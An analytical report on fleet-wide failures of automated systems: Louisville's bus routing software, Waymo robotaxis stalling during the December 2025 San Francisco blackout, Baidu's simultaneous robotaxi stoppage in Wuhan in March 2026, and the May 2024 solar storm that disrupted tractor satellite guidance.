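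A small trial would have exposed the problem but not fixed it. Four months later, 39 percent of principals at schools starting at 9:40 or later said their last morning bus came more than 30 minutes after the start of school, compared with only 6 percent at the earliest-starting schools. By then drivers knew their routes and the district had had time to correct the missing stops. The driver shortage probably explains some of the remaining lateness, but the difference between early-starting and late-starting schools suggests that the timetable still linked too many runs with too little time between them.

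### Ohio, Boston and the replacement

Two Ohio districts had already run into trouble with AlphaRoute. Columbus began using its routes in autumn 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract. Staff could not make changes quickly enough in the company's software, and the district returned to its previous program mid-year, Loller and colleagues reported. Cincinnati paid $150,000 for route analysis, was dissatisfied, and had to redo the routes and inspect every stop. These problems emerged too late to warn Jefferson County before its first contract in June 2021. But its board did not approve the new start times until March 2023, and by then a call to Columbus might have revealed how hard the routes were to change.

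The founders' earlier work in Boston had gone better. Hanlon had been chief operating officer of the city's schools, and his co-founder Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led research on routes and start times there. News reports at the time credited the researchers with helping Boston cut 50 buses and save $5 million. Transportation officials checked and adjusted the routes before using them, and Boston never adopted the recommended start times. Boston's school district now says it only ever used the routing software in a limited capacity. Boston's results support using such a program to draft routes for experienced staff to correct, which is much less than Jefferson County attempted.

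For 2024–25, Jefferson County had six of its own staff plan the routes. According to WDRB, a Louisville television station, they planned to start from 44 pupils per bus, make morning and afternoon routes match again and stop making changes for a period near the end of the summer. Drivers would also get more time to practice. One driver later said the year had been "a dream in comparison" with the one before. But the school board had also cut bus service to magnet schools, so there were fewer pupils to carry, and it is hard to tell how much the better planning helped.

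The district has since bought another routing program, Traversa, for $1,193,681. This time it interviewed eight candidates, and a committee that included routing and special education staff chose the program. WDRB reported in 2025 that the district had already used the program for a summer school and planned to extend it to all schools in 2026–27, with its own routers making the final decisions.

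## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals there went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross a junction without working signals, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe. By early evening there were so many requests that staff answered late, and cars stood waiting at junctions and in traffic lanes. Unlike the delays in Louisville, which had built up separately along each bus's route, these built up in one queue that the whole fleet shared.

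### From the fire to the suspension

The outage cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Waymo (2026) gives the fullest timeline, in written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service.

- Noon: the first signals fail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spend some time in the affected area, and at first they have little trouble.
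- About 3 p.m.: Waymo starts sending cars back to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power.
- About 5 p.m.: requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and replies slow down.
- About 5:55 p.m.: Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or get them to the depot.
- The next day: service resumes, except where the power is still out.

City officials remember the trouble starting earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with driverless cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that a Waymo car blocked firefighters responding to the substation fire itself. If those crews were among the first to respond, at least one car was having trouble well before 5 p.m.

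It is also unclear how far Waymo acted on its own initiative. Lightsource reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie called a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that they had not cancelled trips in progress because their protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. They also said that the power company's estimates of when it would restore power had been too optimistic.

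### What remote assistance does

When a Waymo car is in an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote agent, who replies with information or advice. The car then decides whether to use it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The number on the night of the blackout may have been different.

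According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), software matches each request with a free agent certified for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives. The agent then returns to the pool and takes the next request from any car.

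At a dark signal, a Waymo car treats the junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases it also asked for confirmation and waited for an agent to reply. According to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the company had adopted this rule early in its deployment, erring on the side of asking. The rule had worked in smaller outages. It causes little delay when a few cars ask and each gets an answer within seconds, but when hundreds ask, the cars become tightly coupled, because each new question can delay the answers to all the others.

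About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and at the hearing Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on them in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, answered that the location "had no implications" that night, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's figures support his claim. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad, and the extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped for several minutes.

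### How a queue of cars builds up

An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog could have grown. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal after every 4 minutes of driving and ask for confirmation at half of them. Together they send 100 requests a minute. If each request takes an agent one minute, 70 agents can answer 70 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 30 cars a minute.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car can't reach another signal and send another request. Once 240 cars are standing still, the other 560 send 70 requests a minute, the most the agents can handle. Each car that sends a request then stands for about 3.4 minutes (240 ÷ 70), including the minute an agent spends on it. At any moment, three in ten cars are stationary at a junction.

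Fairly small changes can remove the queue. The table assumes that requests arrive evenly, but they would come in bunches and cause some short waits.

| Change to the example | Cars standing still |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| 89 agents instead of 70 | 89 |
| 630 cars instead of 800 | 70 |
| Cars ask at a quarter of dark signals instead of half | 47 |

In the last three rows, the only stationary cars are those whose requests an agent is already handling. Halving the number of requests cuts the number of stationary cars by 80 percent.

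The real numbers were lower than these, which makes the overload harder to explain. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Spread over the six hours from noon to the suspension, that is about 20 crossings a minute, compared with 140 in the example once the queue has settled. Even if every crossing had prompted a request, answering them would have occupied only about 20 agents, so a pool of 70 should have coped easily on average.

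Several things could explain the difference. The crossings may have been concentrated around 5 p.m., near sunset, when unlit junctions may have prompted more requests. The agents were also serving Waymo's other cities, and perhaps only some had the right certificate. Each answer may also have taken much longer than usual in heavy traffic. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many requests it received per minute and how many agents were available to answer them, but it told Markey that its staffing ratios and the frequency of requests were confidential.

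### 1,593 stops

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA and KQED both report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so each car stopped about twice on average.

More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, unlike in the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026, when Baidu's robotaxis stopped simultaneously. Waymo also points out that some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, not dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one in four crossings would have involved a long stop.

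In the remaining stops, someone had to come and move the car. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders had to move a car twice. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals in all. Carroll complained that city crews had become "default roadside assistance" for the company.

The total time that cars spent obstructing traffic is still not public. The 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, based on a minimum of two minutes each. If the average was ten minutes, the total was about 266 hours. In January, Waymo claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, and the judge presiding over the commission's conference asked, "How?" Waymo released the number three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

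SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Mahmood describing fire engines and city buses "stuck behind helpless Waymos".

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The city's fallback for a blocked road was to call Waymo, so it failed for the same reason as the cars. According to Carroll, Lurie reached Waymo's executives almost at once, but dispatchers can't rely on the mayor to call whenever an ambulance is blocked.

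It is uncertain how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The company says the main causes were the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and human drivers would have jammed some of those streets even without robotaxis. But a human driver who hesitates at a dark signal can reverse or pull aside when an ambulance comes up behind.

### Software or management?

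Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the night an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems, and asked what would have happened if this had been an earthquake.

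Waymo's timeline largely supports him. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The company has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which would have helped at 5 p.m. that day. In the invented example, withdrawing 170 of the 800 cars would have been enough to end the queue.

Suspending rides early would have caused problems too. One resident told Fortune that he needed a car to the airport because the outage had closed his train station. Suspending rides also doesn't clear the streets at once, since cars may have to cross junctions without working traffic lights to reach a depot or a safe place to park.

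Software and management are also harder to separate than Koopman's diagnosis implies. Waymo's engineers had programmed the cars to ask and wait, and the company's main remedy was to change that behaviour. The rule was reasonable for a small fleet, and managers kept it as the fleet grew. It seems that each car did what Waymo had designed it to do, and that nobody had checked what would happen if hundreds did it together.

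*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by Bryant Walker Smith on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, offered several possible explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connection, or the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Or Waymo might have handled the excess requests badly, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. This last explanation best fits Waymo's later account of a backlog and its statement at the hearing that it was creating a triage system for operational problems.

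Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking one another. The resident who spoke to Fortune saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home. Suppose five cars are stopped in a line and all request help. If agents answer the four at the back first, no car can move until the front one gets its answer, and by then the other answers may be out of date. An agent who could see the whole line would start at the front, but Smith suggests that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

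Smith also asks whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has made a safe stop. On the scale engineers use to grade driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe state without help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that if a car waits in its lane for advice in a way a human driver would not, level 3 may be the more accurate label. He has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

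Other companies describe designs that avoid parts of the problem. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a truck should remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Amazon's Zoox wrote that it monitors its remote staff's workload and can put fewer robotaxis on the road if necessary. Tesla lets remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. That could have avoided some tow-truck trips in San Francisco, but it would probably have lengthened the queue, because an agent who is driving one car cannot answer others. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the designs may work less well than described in a citywide blackout.

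### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. In the invented example, reducing these requests was the most effective change. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and given its hotline dispatchers more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Sam Cooper, Waymo's program manager for incident response, admitting that "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city.

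According to KQED, Cooper could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired to handle surges. He also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended. The longest wait on the first responders' line during the blackout was more than 50 minutes. From 1 July 2026, a state law was due to require a person to answer that line within 30 seconds.

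The new blackout setting depends on a person or system recognising the outage quickly. It also has cars consult agents less often, so they will make more decisions alone, including some that an agent would have corrected. That is probably worthwhile at a junction where the signals are out, because the rules are simple and waiting blocks the road. But an earthquake could put out the signals, damage roads and cut phone networks at the same time, and a setting designed for power cuts would solve only part of the problem.

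### Floods, fireworks and closed freeway lanes

Only another large blackout could test this fix directly. The problems that followed in 2026 mostly involved other unusual conditions. On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, and that its cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. The July disruption most resembles December's because it also involved crowded streets in San Francisco, although the traffic signals were presumably working.

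Flooding has remained a problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over a software fault that led some to drive into standing water. In late November, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) still listed flooding among the conditions that driverless cars had recently handled badly in California.

Freeway roadworks are a better test of whether Waymo's fixes last, because regulators recorded the same type of failure before and after a fix. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars in California and Arizona failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone, past warning signs and lights, and that police chased it.

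Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Such recalls usually mean a software update. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). In early November, three cars drove into roadworks on Route 101, one of the two incidents that led to the state's freeway ban.

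California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has an effective fix. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It filed two more federal safety recalls within days of the ban, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026).

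In the freeway incidents on Route 101, the cars drove on when they should have stopped. This was the opposite of their mistake in the December blackout, when they waited for permission they didn't need. Remote assistance can prevent the freeway error only if the car detects the problem and requests help in time, so more agents would not help a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

There isn't enough evidence to say that the blackout update caused the freeway failures. SlashGear mentions earlier reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively, but crossing a dark junction and recognising a construction zone are different tasks. Waymo's cars also had trouble with stopping before the update. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 of them after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Still, engineers face the same trade-off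 in each case, because making a car stop less readily lowers the risk that it will block a road but raises the risk that it will enter a place where it shouldn't be.

### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's crash figures remained good throughout this period. The company told Markey in February 2026 that its cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over their first 127 million miles. It told the March hearing that the reduction in San Francisco alone was 88 percent. By June, the overall reduction had reached 95 percent. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars.

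Raw crash counts are a misleading measure of Waymo's safety. Land Line, a trade publication for lorry drivers, reported that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the state, so its cars would account for most of the crashes even if they were safer than other companies'. The count also leaves out mileage and fault.

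Crash rates don't measure what went wrong in December. They leave out an ambulance that loses 40 minutes behind a stationary robotaxi, or a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone. On the available evidence, Waymo very probably prevents more harm by avoiding crashes on ordinary days than it caused on one bad evening. California barred the cars from freeways but left them on city streets, which is consistent with that assessment. The balance could be different after an earthquake, when many more ambulances would need the roads and stopped robotaxis might block them.

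A regulator could judge these stoppages better by tracking a second rate alongside the crash rate, such as minutes spent blocking traffic per million miles, with the worst hour reported separately. California already requires companies to file quarterly reports of stops lasting two minutes or more, but Waymo says its stoppage data is confidential.

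## The simultaneous stop of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Some passengers sat in stationary cars on elevated expressways for nearly two hours, whereas most of the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco had driven on after waiting for overloaded staff. Police blamed a "system failure", and neither they nor Baidu has published a fuller explanation.

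### What police confirmed and what others reported

Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reports that the Wuhan traffic police's emergency line began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at around 8:57 p.m. Police, transport officials and company staff went out to deal with the cars. In a statement early the next morning, the police said that all passengers had got out safely, no one was injured and the investigation was continuing.

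The number of cars that stopped is less certain. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* traces "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes more than 100 to the police statement. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). That means roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped, or more if police counted only the cars that people had reported.

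Most of the detail comes from passengers. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A trip that usually takes 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. The app still showed the ride as in progress, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

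FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, whose car stopped after turning a corner. The screen showed a driving-system fault and a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who called it a network fault. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system kept cutting off a different passenger's SOS calls, and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

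The evidence for collisions comes from videos and press reports, and there is no official count. Wang mentions footage of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports "some collisions". TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

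### What could have stopped them

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the authorities would publish their findings and the company's corrective measures. In his prepared remarks to investors on 18 May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, came no closer to discussing the stop than a reference to "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to Baidu's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Five months after the official's statement, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. In November, the company claimed an excellent safety record in its quarterly results and reported growth in Shenzhen and Dubai, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). The authorities do not appear to have published any findings since.

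An industry source told The Paper that something unexpected had probably triggered a safety self-check, which stopped the cars. If so, the cars made a safe stop, as their designers intended. That would explain why they halted where they were, but not what triggered the check, which has at least three plausible causes.

| Possible trigger | Evidence so far | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
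| Cloud: Baidu's servers stop answering the cars | The app wrongly showed rides as normal | Server logs, and whether cars using other servers kept driving |
| Network: the cars lose their link to the servers | Staff and a recorded message blamed the network, but some SOS calls got through | The last signal each car received, and the mobile operator's logs |
| Faulty update to software, maps or settings | A map fault had suspended the Wuhan service in August 2024 | The version on each car, and whether restoring the old one cured the fault |

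The exact time each car stopped would also help. If the servers or the link failed, the cars would probably have stopped within moments of each other, or after the same waiting period. A bad update could have stopped them one by one as each installed it, and a bad map could have stopped them as they reached the faulty stretch of road. The time police gave, 8:57 p.m., is only when people started calling.

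Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Jiemian News that so many cars stopping together pointed to a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's systems rather than a failure of the driving software. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because cars that share software can also share a faulty update. Some news reports call the incident a cloud failure, which goes further than the police did.

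The reports describe stoppages only in Wuhan, although Apollo Go served 26 cities at the time, so a failure of servers shared by all the cities is unlikely. A general failure of Wuhan's mobile network is also unlikely, since passengers could still phone the police. Lu said his car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so it could steer and move by then. A fault in Baidu's servers for Wuhan, or in the cars' connection to them, seems to fit these accounts best. But a restart could also have cleared a software fault in Lu's car, and a handful of passengers' accounts are not enough to establish the cause.

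### Why a safe stop did not work here

Stopping in the lane may well have been the cars' emergency protocol, although The Next Web wrote that they "did not activate an emergency protocol". Engineers choose this response because a car with unreliable sensors, or one that has lost contact with the people overseeing it, might hit someone if it keeps going. On a quiet street, the passenger can step out onto the pavement and other drivers have time to go round the car.

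A stopped car is more dangerous on a faster road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 km/h, which is roughly a two-second gap. From 80 km/h the driver needs about 69 metres, but a two-second gap is only 44 metres. If the car in front swerves around a stationary robotaxi at the last moment, the driver behind has to swerve too or hit the robotaxi. Getting out on a fast road is also dangerous, which is why some passengers in Wuhan stayed in their cars even though the doors worked.

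Traffic can take another road around one stopped car, but when 100 cars stop at once, some may block those other roads too. The on-screen promise of help in five minutes was presumably written for one breakdown at a time.

A stopping rule based only on the car's own condition leaves all of this out. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told BBC News that driverless technology may be safer on average than human drivers but can "still go wrong in completely new ways."

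### Keeping a fleet from stopping together

The most direct remedy is for cars to pull over without help. Zhu said that they should ideally move to the roadside rather than stop in a traffic lane. To do this when the connection fails, a car needs its map, its sensors and enough computing power on board, and permission to keep driving for a while. If the nearest exit is 2 kilometres away and the car slows to 60 km/h, it needs two minutes to get there. Driving unsupervised for that long is probably less dangerous than being stopped in a fast lane for two hours.

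Cars can't always pull over. Many elevated roads have no hard shoulder, and a hundred cars heading for the same few exits could block the exits instead of the road. A car whose driving software has failed also can't pull over unless it has a simpler backup computer that runs different software. A backup of the same design running the same update could fail at the same time as the main computer.

Staggered updates deal with that kind of fault. An operator with 1,000 cars might send new software to 10 of them, watch for a day, send it to 100 more and only then update the rest. A fault that appears immediately would stop only 10 cars. Changes to maps and server settings should be staggered too, because they can also halt a car. Staggering would still miss faults that appear only on a certain date or in rare conditions. It also delays urgent repairs. If an update keeps cars from driving into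 floods or roadworks, the cars still waiting for it have the old fault for longer.

An operator can also split a fleet into independent control regions, each with its own servers and connections, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. With four regions of 250 cars, one failure would stop 250 cars instead of 1,000. If the other three regions took over the stranded cars, each would have to handle about 333, a third more than usual. Without enough spare capacity, the takeover could bring down those regions too. All four regions can still fail together if they check passwords with one central server or receive the same update on the same night.

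Baidu may already have had some separation of this kind, since about 900 of its cars in Wuhan may have kept going. Without knowing which cars stopped, nobody outside the company can tell whether a barrier worked or the remaining cars were parked.

An analyst quoted by Wang called for a review of plans for getting passengers out and of redundancy (spare systems that can take over) in the cars, the servers and the links between them. Both are needed, because technical safeguards will sometimes fail and someone then has to move the cars. If a crew needs 30 minutes per car, including the drive there, clearing 100 cars in two hours takes 25 crews, and clearing them in half an hour takes 100. A company won't keep 100 crews waiting for a rare event, but it could train taxi drivers or tow-truck firms in advance and give police a way to move the cars themselves. More remote assistance staff would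 have helped in San Francisco, but they are little use if the cars can't connect to them.

### China's freeze on new permits

On 14 April, three Chinese ministries called a meeting on road tests of driverless vehicles. They told local authorities to inspect their own programmes, correct any problems and improve their emergency response, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). They also planned to have national, local and company-level bodies assess how safe and mature the technology was. Neither this report nor coverage of the meeting by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) mentions a halt to permits.

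Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that China had stopped issuing licences for driverless (level 4) vehicles. The report, carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The ministries did not respond to questions.

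Rivals could keep running the cars they already had. Pony AI said its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were operating normally and that it was still preparing to enter Changsha and Hangzhou. WeRide also reported normal service. Baidu's operation in Wuhan was shut while local authorities investigated.

The freeze makes more sense as a precaution than as a response to a shared fault. Pony AI and WeRide run their own fleets, and nothing suggests that the Wuhan failure affected them. But their cars could have a similar weakness, such as stopping in a fast lane when they lose contact, and the pause gave regulators time to check. It also kept the number of exposed cars from growing while existing services continued. Regulators may have told other companies the cause privately. If they didn't, those companies have had to look for the same weakness without knowing what it was.

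China had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, that time because taxi drivers in Wuhan feared losing their jobs to Apollo Go and residents had protested.

The 2026 freeze lasted about three months. On 23 July, Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported that China was gradually resuming permits in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June (The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026)). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng said it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

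Baidu has returned to Wuhan more cautiously. Residents saw its cars on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers inside, and could book rides in three districts by early August. FintecDaily described a partial restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the busy centre. Users in one district completed trips, while those in another waited a long time and got no car. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its risk notice to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they book.

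A week later, China's legislature began considering a draft road safety law that would hold manufacturers or importers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car is driving itself. A company that denied its system was responsible would have to prove that it wasn't. That would take detailed records of what the car detected, which software it was running and when it lost contact, much the same records that could show why the cars stopped in Wuhan.

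## The loss of satellite guidance during corn planting, May 2024

On the afternoon of 10 May 2024, in the middle of corn planting, a solar storm distorted the satellite signals that tractors across the American Midwest use to steer. Some tractors swerved or tried to drive in circles, and many farmers stopped work for hours. The tractors came from competing manufacturers and worked on thousands of separate farms that had little in common except their reliance on these signals, whereas the robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan all belonged to one company.

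### How a tractor steers by satellite

A satellite receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from several satellites and converting each time into a distance. GPS is the American system. Europe, Russia and China run their own, and newer receivers can use all four. An uncorrected position can still be off by a metre or more, which is more than the typical 30 inches (76 centimetres) between corn rows.

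Farmers get the missing accuracy from a correction signal. The most accurate kind is real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK. A base station at a precisely known location measures the error in the satellite signals and radios it to nearby tractors. Signals reach a tractor a few miles away through almost the same part of the atmosphere, so the error there is almost the same, and the tractor can subtract it to find its position to within a centimetre or two. Other services send corrections by satellite or over mobile phone networks.

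The farmer sets a line across the field. A controller keeps comparing the tractor's position with that line and turns the wheels to close any gap. The farmer still turns the tractor round at the end of each pass and steers past obstacles.

Satellite guidance also switches sections of the planter on and off. The system maps the ground already planted and shuts off each row as it crosses onto that ground or over the edge of the field. No driver could match this by hand. If the edge runs at 45 degrees to the direction of travel, a 40-foot planter moving at 6.25 miles per hour has to shut off 16 rows one after another in about four seconds.

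### What the storm did to the signals

The storm followed a series of eruptions on the Sun. It was the first since October 2003 to reach G5, the highest grade on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) scale, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). Scientists call it the Gannon storm, after the space weather researcher Jennifer Gannon.

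Particles from space knocked electrons loose in the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that satellite signals must cross. Free electrons delay the signals, so satellites seem further away. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the electron count rose from under 10 standard units to more than 60 beneath the columns of northern lights. Each unit adds about 16 centimetres to the distance a basic GPS receiver measures, so the rise adds about 8 metres. Receivers that use two frequencies can remove most of this delay. But uneven patches of electrons also make signals flicker, and a receiver can lose the signal altogether.

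The storm also made the corrections inaccurate. RTK relies on the base station and the tractor receiving signals through the same conditions, which they don't when the northern lights are over only one of them. LandMark Implement, a chain of 20 John Deere dealers in Nebraska and Kansas, told customers in text messages reproduced by Precision Farming Dealer that its base stations were sending bad corrections, which caused "drastic shifts in the field". On Friday evening the company advised farmers to switch off RTK and use satellite corrections, but by Saturday morning it believed those were very inaccurate too.

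The cab display did little to help operators detect the problem. LandMark described one pass with a 10-inch gap to the neighbouring pass, although the receiver showed a value that normally indicates good accuracy. That value only measures how well the satellites are spread across the sky, so it can look fine while their signals are distorted.

The first reports came from North Dakota at about 3 p.m. Chicago time, and later ones came from as far south as Georgia. Farms typically reported about four hours of trouble that afternoon and evening, with after-effects for two more days. In FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*, a NOAA forecaster said that North Dakota farmers' tractors were off by 10 feet. A Kentucky farmer told Strip-Till Farmer that his sprayer was over 30 feet off that day and over 60 feet off the next morning. Griffin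 and colleagues say that the exact area and duration of the outage are still unknown, which makes its cost hard to estimate.

### Why some farmers stopped and others went on

Older receivers fared worse. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* names its StarFire 3000 and 6000 models as the worst affected. According to LandMark, these can use only two of the four satellite systems, while the newer 7000 and 7500 can use all four. Deere claims that the 7000 series "held its own" because it can discard satellites whose signals the storm has disturbed, and one of its product managers promised accuracy of under an inch "no matter what's going on in outer space". But LandMark told customers that the newer receivers "still lost accuracy" and that an upgrade was "not a cure-all". LandMark is the more credible of the two here, because it wrote during the storm and, as a dealer,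 would have profited from selling upgrades.

Another difference was whether the planter still had row markers. A marker is an arm with a disc that scratches a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. The middle of the tractor follows this line, so the arm must reach half a planter's width beyond the planter's end, which is 15 feet for a 12-row planter and 60 feet for the 48-row models. Satellite guidance removed the need for markers, and planters then grew too wide for markers to work easily.

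Agri-Pulse reports that Ryan Hiser, an Ohio farmer, kept planting with markers after his John Deere tractor started to turn the wrong way. Tom VanderWal in South Dakota also used markers, but he couldn't vary the seed rate as his agronomist had planned, because that also relies on the satellite signal. Nick Nemec, also in South Dakota, had removed the markers from his equipment. His tractor left gaps and overlaps of up to six rows, then turned sharply left and started to loop round. He gave up on Friday evening and estimated that he had lost about seven hours.

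Michelle O'Connor, who grows corn in Blooming Prairie, Minnesota, said her John Deere had no switch to go "manual" for planting, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*. Hiser's experience shows that this isn't true of every Deere machine. Patrick O'Connor, from the same town, told MPR News that his tractor "just didn't work" (*Northern lights solar storm interrupted tractor GPS system*, 2024). He stopped on Friday but finished planting corn on Sunday.

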